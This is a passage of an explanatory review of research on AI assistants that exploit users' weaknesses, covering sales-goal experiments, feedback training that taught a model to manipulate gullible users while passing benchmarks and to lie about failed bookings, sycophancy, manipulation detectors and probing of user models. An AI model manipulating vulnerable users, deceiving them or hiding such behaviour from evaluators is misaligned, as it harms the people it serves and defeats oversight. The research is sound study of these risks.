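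The experiment also counts what assistants wrote, not whether customers did what they suggested, and the two can differ. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers conversations about public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. According to Jiang and colleagues, it found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. So the model that uses a customer's money worries most often isn't necessarily the one that costs her the most money.

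### Facts that protect a user

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Safe for Whom?* that helping requires these facts. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money that anyone might ask. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another language model then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

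Answers that scored 5 ("safe") for a generic user scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients and 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability. The gap appeared for all three models and in both fields. Kempermann and colleagues then added as many as five personal details to each question, choosing either those that professionals thought most relevant or those that users said they were most likely to mention. Neither set of details fully closed the gap.

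The exact scores deserve little weight because no human experts checked the ratings, and a model that has just read about a client's debts and loneliness may give any answer a lower score. But the direction of the result is plausible, and it is evidence against having an assistant avoid learning about users' weaknesses. For example, advice to pay off a loan early may be fine for most people but bad for someone with no savings whose work hours have just been cut.

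Models also sometimes promote an expensive product less when a user seems poor. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants whose operators asked them, without insisting, to favor sponsoring airlines. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Eighteen of the models recommended it more than half the time. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers whose requests suggested they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The gap was especially large for Gemini 3 Pro, at 74% and 27%, while Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the flight to both groups at nearly the same rate.

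This need not contradict the finding that financial strain invites exploitation, because the two experiments measured different things. Wu and colleagues counted which flight the assistant recommended, while Jiang and colleagues counted how often it used the customer's situation as an argument. A model could push poorer customers less often and still use their poverty as an argument when it does. The sponsored flight was also always the expensive option, and Jiang and colleagues found that strain mattered less when the assistant had that kind of goal.

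Poverty gave users less protection against harmful products. Some models still recommended a sponsored service likely to hurt the user, such as a predatory lender, when asked a relevant question. GPT-5.1 did so 71% of the time.

Users can also change the behavior. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a repeat of these experiments on twelve models, in which a thirty-token request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, again except when the sponsored product was harmful. Such a request may not help Ruth, because her problem is closer to the predatory loan than to the overpriced flight. She would also have to know that she needed to ask.

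### Models that resisted

The 15 models in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues behaved differently from one another. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, argued for the operator's goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instructions. GPT-5.4-mini followed the goal in 31% of replies when the operator stated it plainly, but its τ for financial strain was −6.7, and fell to −12.0 with a reward on offer. When one operator wanted it to sell a $120 seat selection, it told a customer who was short of money not to bother for a 90-minute flight.

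GPT-5.4-mini evidently noticed that the customer was poor and used the fact to protect her, which favors the dual-use objection. Most of these models have the capability, but their propensity to use it against people varies and probably depends on how developers train them. GPT-4.1-mini, an earlier model from the same company, pushed the goal in 67% of replies and targeted vulnerable customers much as the open-source models did.

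Newer models aren't always better. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest Gemini model in the test, had some of the largest effects (19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for financial strain). Every goal in the experiment also went against the model's own recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-6.1-sol resists giving bad advice or is simply little affected by sales goals. The difference matters to operators with honest products, because many businesses would choose another model if resisting manipulation meant being useless for selling anything.

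### Training that rewards finding susceptible users

Manipulation can also arise without anyone intending it. The main experiment on this is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which studied what happens when a developer trains a model to earn approval from its users, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply.

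The model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users while another language model predicted how satisfied each user would be. Training reinforced the replies with the highest predicted satisfaction and discouraged those with the lowest, and the cycle then repeated with the updated model. In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist for people with problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Some users were *gameable*, meaning a harmful reply could win their approval. Their background notes suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged the harmful behavior. The other users' notes described them as independent, and they approved of sound advice.

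Williams and colleagues found that even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It gave opposite advice to two nearly identical users who differed only in the description of their character. The researchers also got this result with cues other than notes calling a user gullible. Nobody had instructed the model to manipulate users; it learned to tell the two kinds apart because that was how it could earn the highest ratings.

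Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. On two benchmarks for *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) and one for toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as before, even when every user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behavior, so it measures how the model treats the other 98%.

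Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem, with mixed results:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when the safety examples made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's benchmark scores.
- They used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a setting where the chatbot had been lying that a failed booking had gone through, the lies stopped. It began to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to catch.

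The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user's well-being, so an overseer who read only the stated purpose would have thought the model was trying to help.

This supports the inseparability argument's claim that small differences arise by accident, since a safety-trained model became selectively manipulative within a few rounds of training on a reward that sounds harmless. Williams and colleagues point out that when paid annotators rate replies, the model usually has no information about the person rating it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Feedback from users comes with information about them, so the user model lets training match the trick to the person.

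### What larger models do with the same cues

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, extended these experiments to 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They made half of the users gameable and compared how much each model exploited the two halves. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation between size and exploitation of −0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1. In two other settings, where a general chatbot gave advice on risky habits or answered political questions, larger models exploited gameable users more (0.81 and 0.72).

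To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Two differences mattered. Unlike the advice chatbot, the therapy chatbot had a professional role and notes that explicitly identified the user as vulnerable. The advice chatbot could recognize a gameable user only from an approval-seeking writing style. Larger models seemed to treat an explicit statement of vulnerability as a reason for care, but they were also better at detecting and exploiting unstated signs of it.

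That matters for the second sense of inseparability, shared skill. Reading a user's tone helps an assistant to help her, but in these experiments it also made the larger models more dangerous. Deleting the label "vulnerable" from the notes would not have removed the risk, and it might have removed the cue that made the models careful. This is a problem for proposals to protect users by storing less about them.

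The safety training did help. In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without instruction or safety training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while their trained counterparts did so much less. But the models' behavior before the feedback training did not predict which of them would learn to exploit users, and neither did most of the safety benchmarks. A sycophancy test predicted it only where the exploit depended on guessing what the user wanted to hear.

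All of these users were simulated, and the models that Eshuijs and colleagues trained are small and some years old. They also checked the simulated ratings against a second language model and found little agreement. Williams and colleagues respond to doubts about realism by saying that their argument requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies.

There is some evidence for such a minority. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. About 55% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

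*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real users' ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations with the potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than average. When there were signs that a person's value judgments or actions had been distorted, ratings were well below average. When there were signs that their beliefs had been distorted, ratings stayed above average, perhaps because people who have come to believe something false don't know it. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better replies. Still, the pattern would fit with people often rating a conversation before they feel its harmful effects.

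### What an outsider can detect

In the third sense of inseparability, an overseer cannot tell helpful use from manipulative use. Garrabrant was thinking of people who look inside a very advanced system. Jiang and colleagues tested an easier version of the problem, in which an auditor sees the conversation with the customer but not the operator's instructions.

Small language models were trained to tell sales talk that exploited the customer's situation from sales talk that didn't, using replies from the open-source models with a plainly stated goal. Half the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector was right 79% of the time when it read only the assistant's reply, and 83% when it also read the customer's message. General chat models without this training scored 62% or less. The trained detectors worked just as well on GPT and Gemini replies, though they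 had seen none in training.

Earlier attempts to detect manipulation by asking a language model directly had also struggled. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) found that this method almost never flagged innocent assistants but missed 73% of those instructed to mislead the user. Asking the model for a score from 0 to 10 and flagging anything above a low threshold cut the misses to 20%, though such a low threshold would normally cause more false alarms.

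In one test, Jiang and colleagues kept replies that pushed the goal unchanged, replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, and had the judges label each pair again. The label flipped for 4,226 replies. Suppose a reply offers to spread the cost of an expensive treatment over monthly payments. The offer plays on the money worries of a customer who has just said she can't afford the treatment, but it is just information for a customer with plenty of money.

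A detector given only the reply could do no better than chance on these cases, because the wording was the same each time. One given only the customer's message was right 59% of the time, and one given both was right 96% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from simply detecting mismatches between the message and the reply. For example, a reply that mentions tight budgets looks odd when the customer has said money is no issue, and the judges found only 14% of the swapped pairs natural. On those natural pairs, the detector was still right 94% of the time.

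So an outside auditor can tell the two uses apart, but only if the auditor, like the helper, knows about the person's weakness. If a company hid Ruth's messages from inspectors to protect her privacy, it would also make it harder for them to see what the app was doing to her.

The scores are less impressive when manipulation is rare. In one mix of replies, with and without a goal, 9% were exploitative. The best detector on that mix found 67% of them, and 65% of the replies it flagged were exploitative. In 1,000 replies, it would catch 61 of 91 exploitative ones and wrongly flag 32 others. The detectors also made more mistakes with the customers who most need them. When a customer was short of money, one detector missed 29% of the open-source models' exploitative replies, compared with 10% when she had said money was no issue. A sentence that comforts someone about her debts shares most of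 its words with one that uses them to sell her something.

Detectors also have trouble with exploitation of unfamiliar weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random exploitative reply above a random innocent one, where 50% is guessing. When they left one of the four situations out of training, the score on that situation fell from 84% to 73%. Leaving out a whole family of models lowered the score by only 1.4 points. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) concludes more generally that hidden intentions in language models are much harder to spot when an auditor doesn't know what kind to look for. Its tests were easy, with overt manipulation in a single exchange.

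### Who is responsible

The regulator's other problem is showing that the operator is to blame. Models sometimes push an option without being given a goal, so an exploitative message doesn't prove that anyone asked for it. When operators stated their goals plainly, the detectors scored about 95% at telling whether a push came from an operator's goal. When the assistant had to hide the goal, the score fell to 61% for the open-source models and 53% for the closed-source ones. Two human annotators who tried 50 of the hidden cases got 56% and 66% right. The detectors still scored about 90% at recognizing the exploitation itself in replies with hidden goals.

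Training detectors on examples of hidden goals raised the score for closed-source models to 84%. This helps only while operators hide their goals in ways the training examples cover. A detector trained on plain goals scored 88% when the assistant posed as a caring friend, but did no better than guessing when the assistant only stated facts neutrally.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could make operators register their commercial goals, so that questions of responsibility could be settled by checking the register. Neither checking a register nor demanding to see the operator's instructions would help with the accidental case that Williams and colleagues studied, where there is no instruction to manipulate.

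A regulator could also use the matched messages by having inspectors pose as customers, send an assistant pairs of messages that differ only in whether the writer is short of money, and compare the replies. If the share of exploitative replies rose from 10% to 20%, about 200 messages of each kind would normally be enough to detect the increase. The inspectors couldn't remove the operator's goal, so they could measure only the difference between the two kinds of customer, not the difference-in-differences. But they could show that the assistant treated vulnerable people worse without having to prove what anyone intended.

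This would work best for weaknesses that a customer can state in a sentence. Ruth's assistant has a year of her messages, so an inspector would have to invent an equally long history to be treated as she is. Longer conversations also give a manipulator more opportunity. In simulations by Pi and colleagues, users accepted a malicious assistant's recommendation in 36% of scenarios with an extra round of conversation, compared with 15% without one. The assistants that planned ahead often began by agreeing with the user and later introduced the option they had been told to promote.

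## Whether a language model's picture of its user can be divided

The detectors in those experiments read conversations, but a researcher with access to the network can look for the user model itself. To test the first objection there, she can check whether the network represents Ruth's needs separately from her weaknesses. If it does, a developer could erase the weaknesses and keep a working budgeting assistant. The objection would then hold inside the model, at least for facts that are not both needs and weaknesses.

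### Reading an attribute and editing it

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and adjusts them in a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Nobody labels these numbers, so researchers have to find out which combinations carry information about the user.

A *probe* is a simple classifier for this purpose. Researchers collect conversations with, say, stressed and calm customers, record the activations *h*, and fit weights *w* so that the score w·h + b is high for stressed customers and low for calm ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. *Steering* adds a direction *v* to the activations while the model is working:

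h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. If pushing toward "stressed" makes the model write to a calm customer as though she were stressed, the direction influences the output and isn't just a sign of stress.

A direction in a model's activations that detects something well may be poor for changing it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two ways of finding directions in Llama-3.1-8B. One fits the best boundary between two groups of examples, and the other takes the difference between the groups' average activations. Earlier work had suggested that the first method is better for detection and the second for steering. This held for deception and for recognizing high-stakes situations, but reversed for sycophancy. So even if separate probes could detect Ruth's rent problem and her borrowing under stress,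 a developer might not be able to erase one and keep the other.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early work on user models inside a network. The researchers probed LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older Meta model, for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and built a dashboard that let users see and change the model's guesses. Seeing the guesses helped participants notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. The paper acknowledges that it assumes the four attributes are independent, which is doubtful because education and income tend to go together. The assumption matters here because the first objection depends on whether a developer can change one part of the user model without disturbing the rest.

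Later work has mostly studied similar attributes. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced a model's inference about a user's gender, which is neither a need nor a weakness, to individual neurons. The user had mentioned enjoying lifting heavy weights.

### A user model in 128 numbers

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covered more of what an assistant might infer. Its 13 attributes include income, emotional state, trust in AI and whether the user is looking for truth or confirmation. The paper uses "beliefs" to mean the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, which may be wrong.

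Their method uses two copies of the same model and leaves the weights of both unchanged:

1. After a conversation, the researchers ask the model about each attribute in several wordings, with the options in different orders, and average the probabilities it gives to each answer.
2. They run the conversation through the first copy, take the activations at one layer, and multiply them by a matrix A. The result is a list of 128 numbers, v = Ah.
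3. The second copy gets only the question. A matrix B writes the 128 numbers into its activations, so that h′ = h + Bv.
4. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers match the answers from step 1 as closely as possible.

The second copy is not given the conversation, so everything it gets right about the user must have come through the 128 numbers. Holmov and colleagues trained the matrices on about 50,000 conversations.

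To edit an attribute such as income, they added the difference between the average vector for users the model classified as middle-income and the average for those it classified as low-income. In an example from the paper, this edit made the model's travel suggestions cheaper. They tried 86 such changes on 50 conversations each and counted how often the model's answers about the edited attribute changed.

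| Model | Edit through the 128 numbers | Edit to the full activations | Random edit of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, where the edits worked best, changing one attribute also changed an average of 37% of the answers about the other twelve. Answers about the target attribute changed about twice as often, so the edits were only partly selective.

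Some of this spillover is reasonable. A person who learns that a stranger is poor will revise her guess about the stranger's education, and a model that didn't would have a worse picture of people. For each edit, Holmov and colleagues picked the strength that changed the most answers about the target attribute, so a weaker edit might cause less spillover.

However, four of the attributes overlap almost completely: whether the user means well, trusts AI, tolerates its mistakes, and is friendly. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If a developer counted Ruth's trust in the app as a weakness and turned down the model's estimate of it, the same edit would push the model toward treating her as hostile and ill-intentioned. The overlap may partly reflect the training data, since more than half of the conversations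 were adversarial prompts, in which distrust, hostility and bad intent probably often appear together.

Erasing an attribute also raises the question of what replaces it. The 128 numbers are much the same for every user, and Holmov and colleagues interpret their average as representing a default user, who in all three models is male, European, middle-income and emotionally neutral. If an edit moved Ruth toward that average, the assistant would advise her as though she were calm and had money to spare. This could seriously harm her, since Kempermann and colleagues found that advice judged safe for a generic user was often unsafe for a vulnerable one.

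An auditor looking for weaknesses might also miss those that users never state. Holmov and colleagues trained some probes on messages that state an attribute outright, such as "I don't have much money." These probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy (macro-F1) when tested on similar messages. On natural conversations, where the model had to infer the attribute, they scored 0.43, not far above the 0.34 expected by chance. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both kinds of text. So a probe trained on customers who say they borrow under stress might miss Ruth, who has never said so. This fits the earlier finding that larger models were more careful with users whom their notes described as vulnerable but better at exploiting unstated signs.

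### When the inferred need causes the harm

Two studies of sycophancy suggest that an assistant could serve people badly even if its developer separated helpful from manipulative user modeling and kept only the model's estimates of what users need.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to state their assumptions about a user before replying. On questions about personal conflicts, such as whether the user had been in the wrong, the most common two-word phrase in these assumptions was "seeking validation". They also had models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, including that the user wanted emotional support, wanted information, and was right.

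They then trained 63 probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and used the probes' directions to steer the models. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, hedging, and accepting the user's framing of the problem.

Seven of the probes were for the assumption that the user wanted emotional support. Pushing harder with each one increased validation (a rank correlation of 1.00) and hedging (0.96 or higher), but did not consistently change framing. A rank correlation of 1 means that the rating rose at every step, though the steps may have been small. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted company or a sense of belonging also increased validation with every probe, while strengthening the assumption that she wanted information reduced it with every probe.

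The needs that increased flattery are close to loneliness, which counted as a real need on Thomson's test. The models flattered more when steering strengthened their estimate that the user wanted comfort, even though nobody had instructed them to sell anything and the steering added no information about any weakness. This flattery is a harm that removing weaknesses from the user model would not prevent, though it isn't the kind of manipulation the lender practices.

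An objector could answer that wanting comfort differs from needing it. Someone who has treated a friend badly may want reassurance but need to hear that she should apologize. Cheng and colleagues have evidence that models often misjudge even what users want. They showed people questions phrased as requests for reassurance, such as "Does this email sound okay? I'm worried I came off annoying." Participants took 94% of these questions to be seeking reassurance or comfort in ordinary conversation, but only 58% when they imagined asking an AI. The models, having learned from conversations between people, assumed that users wanted validation.

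On this reading, the models misjudged what the user needed, and a better user model would fix the problem. That is plausible, though people may not know what they want from an assistant, and many participants in the experiment described earlier chose the sycophantic assistant. This reading also makes the developer's job harder, because the network would have to distinguish needs from both wishes and weaknesses.

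The steering results are moderately encouraging about editing. Turning the assumptions up or down lowered a general measure of reply quality by at most about 10%, while steering directly against sycophancy lowered it by more than 50%. Cheng and colleagues warn that their directions may partly capture writing styles that accompany a wish for support. They also say that shifting an assumption for every user is often undesirable, since some people do want comfort.

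### A stated feeling and a withheld judgment

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, changed the information the model received about a user's feelings and did not directly edit its activations. They used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one post, a juror recognizes the defendant as someone he disliked at college, keeps quiet about it, and pushes the jury toward a conviction.

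Seven models first judged each post as the story of an unnamed narrator, then received the same text as a message from a user. One model called the narrator's conduct in the juror's story highly unethical, but told the user only that it might have been better to mention the connection. When given a note that the user had been feeling sad lately, the model told him it was understandable to feel some satisfaction.

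When given no note about the user's feelings, the models withheld between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama-3.3-70B) of their critical judgments when they addressed the user. A note that the user had been lonely raised the rate by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and a note about distress raised it by 10.3. Li and colleagues conclude that feelings act as a "vulnerability signal" that suppresses criticism. But a note that the user had been joyful raised the rate by 7.8 points, so more than half of the effect of loneliness may come from mentioning any feeling at all. The baseline conversations had no note, so part of the effect might also come from adding a personal remark.

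The effect varied by model and by where the feeling was mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld 17 to 25 points more criticism, depending on the feeling. Claude's responses changed little when the feeling was in a background note, but it withheld 16 points more criticism when the user had said earlier in the conversation that they were distressed.

In a second set of 400 posts, which stated unpopular opinions, models given negative feelings rarely switched from disagreeing to agreeing. They more often stopped taking a position, which a user might easily mistake for balance. For example, they talked about how heated online discussions can get.

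For the first objection, this is another way loneliness is both a need and a weakness, since a lonely user gets less criticism. Li and colleagues measured whether the model withheld a judgment, not whether the user came off worse. Their experiment covered only one reply, and a gentle first reply to a lonely person may be good care if the criticism comes later.

Nobody has yet combined the two studies. Both used Llama-3.3-70B, so a researcher could check whether the note about loneliness shifts that model's activations along the "wants emotional support" direction, and whether undoing that shift restores the criticism. If it did, the stated feeling would probably soften the model's judgment by leading it to infer that the user wants emotional support. A model that responds more strongly to feelings, such as Gemini, would make a better test, but outsiders can't read its activations.

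### How to test for a division

No study found so far sorts a user model into needs and weaknesses. The 37% spillover in Llama doesn't show whether the two can be separated, because it is an average over twelve attributes. If editing one attribute changed 74% of the answers about six others and none of the answers about the remaining six, the average would still be 37%, but the attributes would divide cleanly into two groups. Holmov and colleagues have published their code and data, so someone could look for such a pattern now. Few of their attributes are clearly needs or weaknesses, though, so a proper test would need a new list.

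A researcher might choose six needs, such as rent that is due and a shortage of company, and six weaknesses, such as borrowing after a bad day and giving way to compliments. Debt advisers or counselors should sort the facts before anyone looks at the network, and set aside those that belong in both groups, such as a gambler's triggers. Users in the test conversations should reveal the facts indirectly, since probes trained on plain statements did badly on natural conversations. The facts should also vary independently. If everyone who was short of rent also borrowed after a bad day, a probe could pass by inferring one fact from the other.

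The researcher would then edit each fact in turn and record how the answers about the other eleven changed. If the network separates needs from weaknesses, editing one weakness should change the answers about the other weaknesses more than the answers about the needs. There are 462 ways to split twelve facts into two groups of six. If the advisers' split showed a larger gap than all the others, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 462.

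The edited assistant would also have to behave differently, which could be tested with Jiang and colleagues' matched customers. With its information about customers' weaknesses erased and a sales goal in its instructions, the assistant should exploit vulnerable customers no more than the matched controls. With no sales goal, its advice should be as good as before. Comparison with a random edit of the same size would show whether any improvement came from erasing that information or from damaging the model generally.

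This part of the test would probably fail for facts like Ruth's stress, because an honest helper could use them too. The objector should expect it to succeed only for facts like a fondness for compliments.

Even then, the model might infer the weakness again from the conversation, at a later layer or in its next reply. Holmov and colleagues edited a single layer, so the test would have to run over many turns to show whether the weakness stays erased.

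A failed attempt to divide the model's picture of its user would be only weak evidence that division is impossible, because these probes look for linear directions and a network could store the facts in a more complicated form. Success would create another problem, because a tool that lets a developer find and erase a model's representation of people's weaknesses would also let a lender find those weaknesses. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse their method to profile users. An operator running an open model on its own machines could also strengthen the model's representation of Ruth's weakness instead of suppressing it.

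## How much a system must know about a person to manipulate them

Critics of premise 1 hold that most help needs little knowledge of a person's mind, so developers can leave the deep model out. That would protect Ruth only if manipulators depended on the deep model, and a lender may not. If a clock and a well-chosen sentence are enough to sell her an advance, a shallow user model gives the lender most of what it wants.

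### Influence without a model of the person

Some tricks work on so many people that a seller can use them without knowing anything about the buyer. One is the decoy effect, which the Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) illustrates with a magazine subscription. A year online costs $59, and a year of print and online together costs $125. Half of the participants also saw a third offer, print alone for $125. Hardly anyone should want it, but it makes the bundle look like a bargain at the same price.

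Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (*Agentic Marketing*, 2026) registered an experiment on five other tricks, including preselecting an option and "confirmshaming", which usually means wording the refusal so that people feel bad about choosing it. Each participant makes 20 choices between two lotteries, ten formatted neutrally and ten with a trick applied to one lottery. The experiment will compare how often the tricks lead people and AI systems to pick the worse lottery. A budgeting app could use any of the five on Ruth the day she installed it.

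A seller can also learn what works on its customers by counting, as Noggle's imagined program does. Services that optimize for engagement, such as time spent or messages sent, do the same. Suppose the app sends the invented customers from before, one in ten of whom is stressed, either the plain comparison or the appeal to stress at random. Over the whole day, 6.7% of customers accept the advance after the appeal and 10% after the comparison. But nearly half of those who ask after nine in the evening are stressed, and at that hour about 20% accept after the appeal and 10% after the comparison. Around 200 late requests for each message would usually be enough to reveal the difference. The app can then send the appeal to customers who ask after nine.

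A program that only counts how people responded to past messages can predict what they will do without attributing beliefs or feelings to them. Another program might predict that Ruth will borrow because it represents her as believing she has earned a treat. Both would send her the same message, and she would pay the same fee. The counting program's ability to predict her behavior doesn't show that it has a theory of mind, because it couldn't predict how she would explain her decision afterwards or how she would react to a message that nobody had sent before.

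Counting requires hundreds of similar cases, and Ruth borrows perhaps once a month. This limit is the best argument that manipulation sometimes needs a deep user model. Suppose she owes her sister money and is ashamed of it. A system trying to exploit that shame would never get 400 trials. It would have to infer from a few remarks how she would react to a mention of her sister, and that takes mental-state modeling.

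### Advisers with a hidden goal

A language model may be able to manipulate a stranger without any trials. In the experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people discussed ready-made problems with GPT-4o. The problems were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker within a budget, or emotional, such as coping with criticism at work. Each problem had four possible solutions, one good and three harmful. One harmful tracker, for instance, was cheap to buy but needed a subscription that eventually took the buyer over budget.

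Participants rated the four options from 1 to 10, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. One group's assistant had instructions to help them. The second group's assistant had a hidden goal that earned it 100 points for getting the person to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. The third group's assistant had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics.

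The researchers then compared the odds that a participant rated the promoted, harmful option above the good one. In the financial problems, the odds were 5.24 times as high with the hidden-goal assistant as with the helpful one, and 7.96 times as high when the hidden-goal assistant also had the list of tactics. In the emotional problems, they were 5.52 and 5.71 times as high. Odds ratios can make the difference in the share of people look larger than it is. If 10% of the helpful assistant's group had preferred the harmful option, a ratio of 5.24 would mean that 37% of the hidden-goal group did, and a ratio of 7.96 would mean that 47% of the group with the added tactics did.

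The list of tactics made no clear difference overall, so the lender might not need to hire a psychologist. But the experiment doesn't show what a manipulator can do with no knowledge of a person, because all three assistants received the participant's scores on a short personality test, and those with a hidden goal were told to reason about the person's beliefs, desires and emotions before replying. In one respect the assistants had less information than Ruth's app has. The problems were hypothetical, so they had little chance to use a participant's own debts or loneliness. The participants also only rated options, and lost nothing by rating them badly.

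The much larger experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also gave people a chance to act on their opinions. The 10,101 participants first gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third then read one-sided information cards. The others talked for at least five turns with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had been secretly instructed to move their opinion in a particular direction. For half of these people, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency, while for the other half it was instructed not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could commit part of their bonus payment, for example by donating to a campaign or investing according to their chosen plan. The campaign, the funds and the supplements were fictitious.

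Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics and found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they didn't. If the tactics had caused most of the persuasion, people who talked to the model instructed to manipulate should have changed their minds far more often. On policy, both versions of the model beat the cards on three of the four measures, and neither beat the other. On finance, the instruction to manipulate helped on one measure, strengthening an opinion that the person already leaned toward. On health, it produced more reversals of opinion, while the version without it was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so those give the firmest comparison between how often the model tried to manipulate and how well it succeeded.

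Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes of opinion, while maligning other people and making participants doubt their surroundings were correlated with larger ones. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference. The model may have appealed to fear when participants were already resisting, and that resistance would then explain both why it used the tactic and why the tactic failed.

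The researchers left highly personalized manipulation to later work, so we can infer little from the results about what a year of Ruth's messages would add. The results do suggest that a model with a goal can often sway people in a short conversation without the tactics that most obviously play on feelings. Not all of that influence is manipulation, since the measures also count people persuaded by good information. The cards were a demanding standard in one respect, because they were also one-sided.

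Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, measured help and harm on the same scale. Participants set up a savings plan and chose between two providers whose funds followed the same index. Let *x* be the amount a person puts into the fund each period, β the fee on each purchase, and α the share that the provider takes at the end. The final value is

(x − β)(1 − α) · M,

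where M depends only on how the market moves and is the same for both providers. One provider charges less per purchase and the other takes less at the end. Suppose, with invented fees, that provider A charges $1 and 4%, and provider B charges $3 and 2%. For someone who invests $50 a period, A is better, because 49 × 0.96 is about 47.0 and 47 × 0.98 is about 46.1. For someone who invests $200, B is better (193.1 against 191.0). The providers are equal at $99, and whatever the market does, nobody gains by picking the wrong one.

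A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini promoted one of the two providers, chosen at random. When it promoted the better one, the share of people who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher than among people without advice. When it promoted the worse one, the share was 29.3 points lower. Other participants acted as human advisers and earned a commission if the investor chose the provider they promoted. Their advice shifted choices in the same directions, but the chatbot's effect was 9.9 points larger when promoting the better provider and 13.6 points larger when promoting the worse one.

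Presenting the chatbot as the bank's own, with a disclosed interest in the decision, did not weaken its influence. This suggests that making Ruth's app disclose its commission might not protect her.

The experiment also shows how little an adviser may need to know about a customer. To advise her well on this choice, an assistant needs to know only how much she invests. A company that earns more from provider B and wants to sell it to everybody doesn't need to know the amount.

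### What personal information adds

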